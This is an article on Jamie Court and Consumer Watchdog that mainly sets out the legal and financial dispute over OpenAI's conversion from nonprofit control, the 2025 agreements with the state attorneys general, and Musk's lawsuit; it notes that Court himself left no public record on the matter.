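# Jamie Court, Consumer Watchdog and OpenAI's restructuring

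## Jamie Court, Consumer Watchdog and the dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit

Jamie Court (born 1967) is an American consumer advocate and the president of Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit in Santa Monica, California, that campaigns on insurance, health care, energy, privacy and political reform. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2024 and 2025 its leaders tried to free the business from the charity's control, and dozens of public-interest groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware (each state's chief legal officer, who also supervises charities) to stop the change or put conditions on it. No public statement on the restructuring by Court or Consumer Watchdog has come to light. The letters to the attorneys general came from other organizations, though Consumer Watchdog would have fitted easily among them.

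### Court's campaigns

Harvey Rosenfield founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985 and later wrote Proposition 103, the insurance ballot measure that California voters passed in November 1988. It promised rate cuts of at least 20 percent, tied car insurance premiums mainly to a driver's safety record, mileage and experience, and made the state's insurance commissioner an elected official. The campaign had $2.9 million to spend against the industry's $63 million. Court left Pomona College in 1989 and went door to door raising money for the measure's enforcement. He joined Rosenfield at the group in 1994 and became its president in 2003. The group still defends Proposition 103, which critics now blame for California's insurance troubles.

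Court became known in the 1990s for fighting health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that limit which doctors and treatments their members can use. He faxed lawmakers an "HMO casualty of the day", with the patient's face and story. He also dumped a truckload of pinto beans at an HMO industry conference, a joke about "bean counters" overruling doctors. In 1996 Consumer Watchdog and the California Nurses Association put a patients' bill of rights on the ballot as Proposition 216, which lost with 38.7 percent of the vote. The group then took its demands to the legislature, which passed most of them.

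Consumer Watchdog later targeted Google. In 2010 it checked the wireless networks at the home of Jane Harman, a California congresswoman, to see whether Google's Street View cars could have tapped them. The same year it ran a cartoon in Times Square that showed Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, as an ice-cream man collecting data on children. The group's methods hardly changed between campaigns. It used a ballot measure where one was possible, staged stunts for the cameras, and pressured officials and executives by name. Unlike the Google campaign, which was about privacy and market power, the OpenAI dispute centered on charity law.

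### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2024

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware as a nonprofit on December 8, 2015. Its leaders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Donors promised $1 billion. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a coalition set out this history for California's attorney general, says it is unclear how much of that money arrived. OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to funding AI research for the public's benefit. The certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to that purpose and said that no part of its income or assets could benefit a private person. Altman said at the time that seeking a profit would create "misaligned incentives".

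Those terms gave rise to a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use assets given or dedicated to a charitable purpose only for that purpose. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), an earlier letter from many of the same groups, cites a 1964 California Supreme Court ruling that a charity must use contributions "only for the purposes for which they were received". A charity can own a business, but its directors cannot let the gains go to insiders or divert the assets to another purpose because it is more profitable. A charity has no shareholders who could sue when directors break these rules, so the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing them.

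By 2019 the research was expensive and investors were interested. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, and moved its staff, work product and computing resources there. It also capped what investors could earn, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Public Citizen, a national consumer group, wrote to California's attorney general that first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money and that OpenAI had indicated later rounds would have lower caps. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion.

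Microsoft's terms show how far off that excess could be. According to the San Francisco Foundation coalition, Microsoft invested $10 billion in return for up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its money. It would then take 49 percent, and the nonprofit 2 percent, until Microsoft reached a cap of $92 billion. The coalition drew these figures from press reports and commentary, not from the contract, so they are best treated as approximate. If they are roughly right, the nonprofit's claim would pay out large sums only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

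The nonprofit's other asset was its control of the business, which its board used in November 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and several of the directors left. The board kept its formal power, but how much real power it still had became one of the main points in dispute.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's formal power too. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI proposed to name its existing mission as that benefit. The nonprofit would hold shares, but, in OpenAI's words, "The PBC will run and control OpenAI's operations and business."

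Before the change, the nonprofit's directors oversaw the business and were responsible for its charitable purpose. Afterwards, the nonprofit would be one shareholder in a company whose own directors had to consider investors' returns as well as the mission. A lot of money was at stake. A funding round in October 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and by February 2025 newspapers were reporting $300 billion. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion investment round led by the Japanese group SoftBank.

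Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had authority over the charity because it was a Delaware corporation, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta had authority because OpenAI had its headquarters and main activities in his state. OpenAI registered to do business in California in January 2016 and joined the attorney general's registry of charitable trusts in 2017. As the signers of the San Francisco Foundation letter pointed out, California's charity law covers organizations chartered elsewhere that operate in the state. Bonta could investigate, demand testimony under oath and go to court to protect the charity's assets.

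### The record on OpenAI

The closest thing to a comment on the dispute from Court's organization is *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*, an undated post by Justin Kloczko, who covers technology and privacy for Consumer Watchdog. Kloczko supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. He mentions OpenAI once, arguing that decades of California regulation have not held back "the Googles, Apples and Open AIs of the world". He wrote the post while the bill was still in committee, months before OpenAI announced its December plan, and he does not mention the company's nonprofit.

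Court and Consumer Watchdog are also missing from the two most important lists of signatories. Some thirty foundations and advocacy groups signed the San Francisco Foundation letter of January 29, 2025 (misdated 2024 on its first page), and more than fifty organizations signed the San Francisco Foundation petition of April 9, 2025.

It is less clear whether Consumer Watchdog belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups that grew out of this effort. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI. The announcement, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), puts the membership at more than 60 groups but names only a few, so the absence of Consumer Watchdog's name is weak evidence that it is not a member.

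Court also has no known opinion on the outcome. In October 2025 Bonta signed off on a revised restructuring that gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to CalMatters (2025). Court writes opinion articles and comments on the radio, so he may have discussed OpenAI somewhere that left little trace. Without a document, there is no way to tell whether he wanted the conversion blocked, wanted a higher price for it, or had no view.

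Other critics left a paper trail:

- Public Citizen wrote to Bonta in January 2024, nearly a year before OpenAI published its plan. As Insurance Journal (2024) reported, it asked him to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status. In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, it later urged both states to reject a proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.
- Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, according to The Markup (2025).
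- The authors of Not For Private Gain, an open letter whose signers included former OpenAI employees, asked for a halt to the restructuring and for the nonprofit to keep control.
- Those authors joined EyesOnOpenAI and a watchdog group called The Midas Project in August 2025 to organize an open letter calling on OpenAI for more transparency. Encode (2025) counted more than 100 signers, among them the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

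Court's group, Consumer Watchdog, is separate from Public Citizen, the organization most easily confused with it. Both are consumer groups that grew out of the circle of Ralph Nader, who founded Public Citizen and campaigned alongside Rosenfield in the 1980s. Robert Weissman, who wrote the January 2024 letter, was Public Citizen's president and did not speak for Consumer Watchdog.

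## The charitable-trust case against the conversion, and OpenAI's answer

The groups that did write to the attorneys general wanted different outcomes but relied on the same legal argument. They argued that investors could not take over charitable property without paying its full value, and that the nonprofit could not simply pick a new purpose for the money.

OpenAI's fullest answer is *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a 13-page letter that two outside lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, sent to Bonta on May 15. They were replying to the San Francisco Foundation coalition's petition of April 9. On May 5, OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, so the lawyers were defending a different plan from the one the petitioners had challenged.

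### The legal argument

The critics began with the "irrevocably dedicated" clause in OpenAI's founding certificate and a 1953 California Supreme Court ruling, *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*. Public Citizen (2024) explained in its first letter to Bonta that the court treated everything a charitable corporation owns as if a donor had given it solely for the declared purpose. The ruling matters because donations account for little of OpenAI's value. Not for Private Gain (2025) put them at $130.5 million in total, compared with a company value of $300 billion. The San Francisco Foundation coalition therefore also counted the early research, including the language model GPT-2, as charitable property, along with the staff and organization that produced it.

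Bonta's office accepted at least the starting point of the charitable-trust argument. In December 2024 one of his deputies, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI that its assets "are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

OpenAI's lawyers did not attack this premise directly but argued that even if a charitable trust covered all the assets, nobody had diverted them. In 2019 the nonprofit had transferred property to the for-profit arm in return for a capped stake, which an independent valuation had put at fair market value. It also kept the right to profits above the investors' caps. On this account, the charity had exchanged its property for an asset of equal value, which it still owned. The lawyers added that the coalition's precedents involved telemarketers who raised money under false pretenses and charities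 accused of giving property to their own members. Those differences are real, but the coalition cited the cases for a general rule that does not depend on fraud.

Much then depends on whether the 2019 exchange was fair, which is a question of fact. The lawyers gave no figure for the valuation and did not name the firm that made it. The coalition also complained that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to California's attorney general. The lawyers replied that it had, and cited a registration renewal dated November 30, 2020, about 20 months after OpenAI announced the new structure.

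Delaware's role raised a separate legal problem, because courts normally leave a corporation's internal affairs to the law of the state that chartered it. The coalition conceded that Delaware law governed matters like OpenAI's bylaws and board meetings. But it said California qualified for an exception, described by a California appeals court in 2012, for cases where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while they were cooperating with both states. Five months later, OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) which records that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

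Even full payment would not have been enough, because a charity cannot move its assets to any good cause it chooses. In 1977 a California appeals court stopped a corporation that had long run a hospital from spending its assets on medical clinics instead. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, of UCLA School of Law, set out the usual test in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). A court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court may approve a new purpose, which must be as close as possible to the old one.

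OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have turned to charitable projects in health care, education and science. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought OpenAI would probably fail both parts of the test. Its purpose was neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. The remaining ground was impracticability, and they doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit rules would persuade a court.

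In May OpenAI's lawyers answered that the mission would stay the same for both the nonprofit and the new company, so there was no change of purpose to approve. They said OpenAI was serving that mission through an AI tutor built with Khan Academy, $50 million in support for research institutions, and free access to ChatGPT, which more than 500 million people were using. OpenAI had also appointed an advisory commission to guide the nonprofit's giving. One member was Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, which had signed the petition. But the nonprofit's planned work was still largely in health, education and science, and the lawyers did not explain how that would meet the test Chan Loui and Horwitz described.

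One of the coalition's weaker claims was that OpenAI's 2020 amendment of its certificate, which removed a commitment to open-source technology, was an illegal diversion of assets. In the original text, OpenAI had promised only to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable", and the coalition acknowledged serious arguments against releasing powerful AI openly.

The coalition also argued that OpenAI had broken the terms of its federal tax exemption by letting investors and employees profit. OpenAI replied that a charity may pursue its mission through a business, as the Mozilla Foundation does through the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is loose, because Mozilla's company had commercial deals with Google and Yahoo, whereas Microsoft had a claim to a large share of OpenAI's profits. OpenAI's lawyers had a stronger argument that tax status was a matter for the Internal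 Revenue Service, since Bonta's office had taken the same position a month earlier.

### The Blue Cross precedent

The critics cited a 1990s case in which the law was applied. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, had transferred its assets to a for-profit subsidiary. The state made it distribute the value of all its nonprofit assets, more than $3.2 billion, to foundations that make health care grants. Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported that the money created two foundations. Public Citizen called the case a "blueprint" for OpenAI.

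Weissman went further in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025), saying that every state where a Blue Cross insurer converted had required such a payment. That may be too strong, since the 2004 study that his letters cite for the California figure has a subtitle about how states "Protected or Failed to Protect the Public Interest". In another California case, the California Wellness Foundation, whose president signed the April petition, got its start from the charitable assets of the insurer HealthNet.

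The sequence of events in California resembles OpenAI's. In both cases, a charity built something valuable with the help of its tax exemption, moved it into a for-profit subsidiary, and later faced an argument over what the public was owed.

OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison, saying the 1990s actions relied on a statute about nonprofits that run health facilities, which could not apply to an AI company. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the coalition relied mainly on general charitable-trust law and California's act for supervising charities, neither of which is limited to health care. The lawyers also said that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting, since it would survive and keep control of the business. That objection is stronger, provided the nonprofit's control is real. Weissman conceded to Marketplace that the Blue Cross story was "not exactly what OpenAI is doing".

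Another difference helps explain why the critics disagreed among themselves. A health foundation can stay close to an insurer's original purpose by spending the insurer's money on health care. It is much less clear that money can replace a charity's direct control over a technology it exists to keep safe.

### Dissolve the nonprofit or keep it in control

Public Citizen thought the nonprofit had already lost control of the company. It pointed to the pressure that brought Altman back in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire him and the entire staff, and employees threatened to leave while they were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. California law allows the attorney general to seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. In January 2024 Public Citizen asked Bonta to consider doing that and to use the value of the assets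 to endow one or more foundations for AI ethics and safety.

Public Citizen kept adding evidence. Weissman pointed out in *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund that OpenAI managed but had not invested in. The group's third letter, which it announced in *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, was about the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders.

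By September 2024 a conversion looked likely, and Public Citizen (2024) proposed conditions for it. OpenAI would pay for an independent expert board that would report to the attorney general and decide when the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI would then have to license the technology free of charge to California and the federal government, or perhaps transfer it to California outright. Weissman admitted this was "unorthodox".

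OpenAI's lawyers, by contrast, said the nonprofit had come out of the events of November 2023 stronger, with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. They called it an "outrageous claim" that employees had backed Altman for the money. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who published the lawyers' letter in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), quoted an anonymous former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman as saying that people had millions of dollars at stake. One witness cannot establish the motives of hundreds of people, but the pending share sale makes the account plausible.

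Not for Private Gain, whose signers included Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, asked for nearly the opposite of dissolution. It argued that the price hardly mattered, because no sum would put the nonprofit in as good a position to influence AGI as it already held. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

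They asked Bonta and Jennings to preserve six safeguards:

- The mission comes before profit.
- The attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the mission.
- Investors' profits stay capped.
- Most directors are independent.
- AGI belongs to the nonprofit.
- OpenAI keeps the promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first.

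The December plan would have ended the mission's priority over profit and the attorneys general's power to enforce that priority, and it left the other safeguards in doubt. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission. The signers wanted to know what had changed since then.

Public Citizen had a practical objection to this remedy. Weissman had written that after the "November purge" it was "very hard to imagine any future board re-imposing the nonprofit purpose". The Not for Private Gain signers had seen this problem and asked for a board with its own staff and budget, and for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure. Legal precedent offers little help in judging whether that would be enough, because the answer is a guess about how people behave under pressure.

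The April petition fell between these positions. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED that the coalition did not oppose every conversion of a nonprofit. It wanted Bonta to:

- investigate, with forensic accounting, and sue to halt the restructuring until he had resolved the concerns about assets, control and purpose
- obtain a full account of every asset OpenAI had received, spent, invested or developed
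- have the assets valued at no less than $97.4 billion, counting the nonprofit's right to control the company
- move all the charitable assets to charities independent of OpenAI.

Fortune contrasted the coalition's focus on fair market value with the open letter's focus on control. The petitioners also objected at length to the loss of control, but their remedy would have exchanged that control for money that someone else would spend. They did not ask for the nonprofit to be formally dissolved, but it would have had little left to do after giving up all its charitable assets.

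The coalition used a much larger number in its publicity. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* refers to "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets. That was the reported value of the whole company, including the interests of Microsoft, other investors and employees, so the nonprofit could not have owned all of it. The petition's minimum of $97.4 billion is easier to defend, because an investor group led by Musk offered that sum for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025.

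### What control is worth

An ordinary share is a claim on part of a company's profits, and a controlling interest also lets its owner choose the directors and set strategy. Buyers of whole companies usually pay extra for that power, and Public Citizen put this "control premium" at 20 to 30 percent of the value of the enterprise. It applied the low end to a reported valuation of $150 billion and estimated the premium at $30 billion. The high end would be $45 billion.

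The percentage applies to the whole company because the nonprofit controlled all of it, however few shares it held. Suppose its claim on profits had been worth 10 percent of the company. As ordinary shares, that would come to $15 billion. Adding the low-end premium would bring the total to $45 billion, three times as much. (Public Citizen did not know the nonprofit's actual share.)

It thought even this was low. A buyer normally gets to run a business differently, but OpenAI's new controllers would also get to run it for profit, whereas the company's existing rules put the mission first. Removing the profit cap would also take away a separate asset, the nonprofit's right to everything above the cap. Public Citizen later suggested pricing that right by estimating what the company would be worth with the cap still in place, and treating the gap between that figure and its current value as the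 minimum owed. But investors had reportedly made the 2024 funding round conditional on ending the cap, so the $150 billion valuation may already have included some of the gain from the conversion. The $30 billion figure came from a rule of thumb, so it was useful for opening a negotiation but couldn't replace an appraisal.

Under the December plan, the nonprofit might have received nothing for giving up control. OpenAI had offered it shares in exchange for its existing economic interest, and the Not for Private Gain signers pointed out that this offer left out control. Chan Loui and Horwitz likewise wrote that fair value had to include compensation for losing control.

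OpenAI replied in May that no control was changing hands, so there was nothing to compensate. Its lawyers dismissed Musk's offer as a "sham bid" and irrelevant in any case. The argument against compensation holds if the nonprofit's power stayed the same. But Tyler Whitmer, one of the Not for Private Gain organizers, told Lovely that the right to hire and fire the new company's directors was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had before. Those directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the mission. On that view, the nonprofit was giving up some control and was owed some payment, but neither Whitmer nor Lovely estimated how much.

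### The need for capital

OpenAI defended the restructuring mainly as a way to pay for its mission. Its lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Among its competitors, Meta planned to invest up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion. OpenAI could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. The lawyers said that many potential investors had turned it down for that reason, and that those who did invest had insisted on changes to the structure. OpenAI also argued that if it fell behind, AGI might end up in the hands of companies with no charitable duty.

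Lovely saw a contradiction with a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. The two statements could both be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even when many investors decline.

The Not for Private Gain signers had a more basic objection, which was that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI go well for humanity, and building it first was only one possible means. If another responsible developer was ahead, the charter committed OpenAI to helping it. The case for OpenAI winning the race also depended on the world being better off with OpenAI in front, and the signers thought the nonprofit's legal duty to the public was the main reason to believe that. They pointed to reports of rushed safety testing and to a broken promise to give a safety team 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

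They also noticed that investors' complaints, as OpenAI described them, were mostly about its unusual capital structure and profit caps. Those complaints might justify simpler shares, but they were not a reason for the nonprofit to lose control. OpenAI's change of plan in May supports this point, because the company then proposed to raise the money with the nonprofit still appointing the board.

The dispute was more factual than the long lists of cases suggest. On the law, the two sides disagreed chiefly over whether investors' returns from a charity's subsidiary are a forbidden private benefit, and whether the old hospital and insurance cases were relevant to OpenAI. They also disagreed about whether the nonprofit's board was really in control, whether the nonprofit had received fair value in 2019, and how badly the structure had hurt fundraising. Bonta had the power to investigate those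 factual questions, while the critics had to rely on press reports and public filings.

### Musk and Meta

Two of the conversion's opponents, Meta and Musk, had commercial reasons to want OpenAI slowed. According to The Markup, Meta told Bonta that approval would let startups enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they began to make money. Musk, who by then owned a rival, xAI, was suing to stop the conversion.

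OpenAI's lawyers used this against the petition. They wrote that the company's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial gain, and that the petition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Lovely counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk in the letter. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying the groups worked with Musk while emailing their members to offer partnerships. The Not for Private Gain group said that none of its signers worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one.

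Weissman's second letter used Musk's legal complaint as evidence, and the petition used his bid to set a minimum price. But OpenAI's lawyers produced nothing to show that Musk or Meta had paid for or directed the groups' work. In April 2025, Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit because it did not see how the case served the public interest, according to Tong in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office was already conducting its own investigation of OpenAI.

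## The 2025 change of plan, the agreement with the states and its results

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the business after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It took OpenAI until October to settle how that control would work and how much of the company the nonprofit would own.

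### The three arrangements compared

In December, OpenAI (2024) had offered the nonprofit shares "at a fair valuation" and a role running charitable projects. The May 2025 revision gave it both shares and control. The October 28 recapitalization kept that arrangement and specified the figures.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | October 2025 recapitalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the PBC's directors | Shareholders, the nonprofit being one of them | The nonprofit | The nonprofit alone, though other shareholders can remove some directors |
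| What the nonprofit owns | Ordinary shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion | A large shareholding of unstated size | 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant and special voting shares |
| The profit cap | Not mentioned, but investors would get ordinary shares | Abolished | Abolished |
| What the attorneys general can enforce | The duties of a grant-making charity, with almost no reach into the business | The nonprofit directors' duties, including how they use their control | The same duties, plus about 20 specific commitments |

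The organizers of the earlier open letter reviewed the outcome in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They estimated that the $30 billion stake under discussion in January 2025 would have been 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. They thought October's terms were much better than December's but worse than the 2019 structure, under which the nonprofit managed the business directly. They regretted the loss of one safeguard they had asked for, the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Microsoft's license no longer excluded AGI, and the company could now sell it like any other product.

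Altman justified dropping the profit cap by saying that it had made sense when one AGI developer might dominate, but not in a world with many. However, if competition keeps profits modest, investors never reach the cap and lose little by keeping it. The cap matters most if one company earns enormous sums, which Altman now considered less likely.

### What OpenAI promised the states

OpenAI made most of its commitments to both California and Delaware. They appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, and in Delaware's statement of no objection, which Jennings announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return, neither state would oppose the deal.

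On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On other matters, they can balance the two. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee must approve the company's actions on safety and security and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The definition of a safety decision is the weak point. The committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not clearly cover matters such as lobbying.

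The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board and may attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI had one year to arrange for a second nonprofit-only director. All other directors could serve on both boards. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers would train them each year on their separate duties. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

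The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, or a significant reduction in its own special voting rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He has no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change. The MOU also allows the nonprofit's board to give up its Class N stock, the special shares that give it control. OpenAI agreed to make senior company staff available to Bonta's office every quarter and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year.

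California Attorney General Bonta listed "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" among his gains in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The actual promise is weaker, because OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state subject to the directors' legal duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission. It must also give 21 days' notice before moving either one. The clause reads partly like economic development policy, but it also helps preserve Bonta's authority over the charity.

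### What the nonprofit received

If 26 percent of a company is worth $130 billion, the whole company is worth $500 billion. These figures give the size of the new stake, but they don't show whether it was a fair exchange for the old one, because the two pay out very differently.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the old caps would have let investors and employees keep the first $600 billion OpenAI ever paid out, with everything after that going to the nonprofit. The alternative in this example is a fixed 25 percent share for the nonprofit.

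| Total OpenAI pays out (invented) | Nonprofit's old claim above the cap | Fixed 25 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $125 billion |
| $800 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $500 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the fixed share below $800 billion, but gives up 75 cents of every additional dollar above that. An appraiser would have to estimate how likely each outcome was, so the old claim had some value even if the most likely payout fell below the cap. The real crossover point is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed its caps in full.

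The fixed share's one clear advantage is that the nonprofit does not have to wait for investors to reach their caps. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said the share gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He also announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and technical defenses against AI risks, but gave no timetable for spending it.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure* promises "significant additional equity" without giving an amount. The warrant could restore some, though probably not all, of what the nonprofit lost at the top of the range. In the last row of the table, it would have to raise the nonprofit's share from 25 percent to 94 percent to match the old claim. The Not For Private Gain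 organizers worried that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for the company's rapid growth, when the nonprofit's own committee is supposed to slow the company down when necessary.

A later, partial valuation, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), put the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. That is a poor guide to its future giving, since the recapitalization closed only two months before the year ended.

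### Whether the states had independent financial advice

In the Fortune opinion article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), EyesOnOpenAI members Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy claimed that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value". The claim is misleading, at least for Delaware. Bloomberg's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported in May that Jennings planned to hire an investment bank for an independent valuation, and her October announcement names the firm she retained, Moelis & Company.

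But Jennings did not publish Moelis's conclusions or a figure for what the nonprofit gave up, so the public cannot check the independent advice Delaware received. It is less clear whether California had such advice. The MOU mentions Bonta's "advisors" without naming any, and it records that he relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI says its nonprofit's board also had independent financial advisers, but the board chose them itself.

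### The case for the deal and the objections

The attorneys general started with a plan that would have left the nonprofit with shares but no control. The nonprofit now appoints every PBC director, can block an unsafe release and owns a stake more than four times the size of the one reported in January. The attorneys general also obtained specific promises, which are easier to enforce than a general duty to pursue a mission. Otherwise, they would have had to sue over the disputed facts and old precedents that divided OpenAI and its critics, and they might have lost. A long lawsuit might also have delayed the investment that the value of the nonprofit's stake depended on.

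Some of the deal's critics accepted much of this. The Not For Private Gain organizers called the result "a substantial improvement over OpenAI's original restructuring proposal", though they thought it contrary to the charity's mission. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters, in a story LAist republished as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, that under the terms, the safety committee would have a "pretty active role". He wanted to see who would serve on it and how close they were to the company.

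Public Citizen rejected the deal's premise because it thought the nonprofit had lost control of the business long before. Weissman had dismissed the May revision as a commitment to the status quo. In its September 2025 letter, the group added newer evidence, including OpenAI's lobbying to stop states from regulating AI and its plan to invest in a brain-interface company that Altman was reportedly co-founding. In *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, Weissman predicted that the foundation would behave like a corporate foundation, doing some good work but never opposing the company's interests. He again urged the states to dissolve it.

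Weissman also argued that the foundation's votes would protect OpenAI's managers from other shareholders. The Not For Private Gain organizers feared nearly the opposite, that investors might vote out directors who took the mission too seriously. Shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Weissman's argument is stronger here, because if the foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, about nine-tenths of all the other shares would have to support it. Microsoft, with roughly 27 percent of the company, could block the removal by siding with the foundation. As Aguilar and Bracy noted, the foundation could even sell its ordinary shares and still choose the board through its Class N stock.

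EyesOnOpenAI objected mainly to the overlapping boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters. She also feared that other startups would copy OpenAI to avoid taxes. The objection to the overlap is more serious, because most of the agreement's protections require the nonprofit's directors to check decisions they may have just made as directors of the company. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and the agreement gave him regular meetings for that purpose.

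### The Musk verdict and the calls to reopen the deal

Musk's lawsuit reached trial in the spring of 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, and he also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit dismantled. On May 18 a nine-person jury in Oakland rejected his claims after deliberating for two hours. The jury was only advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding.

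OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue for breach of charitable trust. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least known to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Because the jury ruled on timing, it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and the verdict neither vindicates nor undermines the October deal. It also did not settle whether an attorney general could still bring such a claim, since the finding concerned Musk's own delay.

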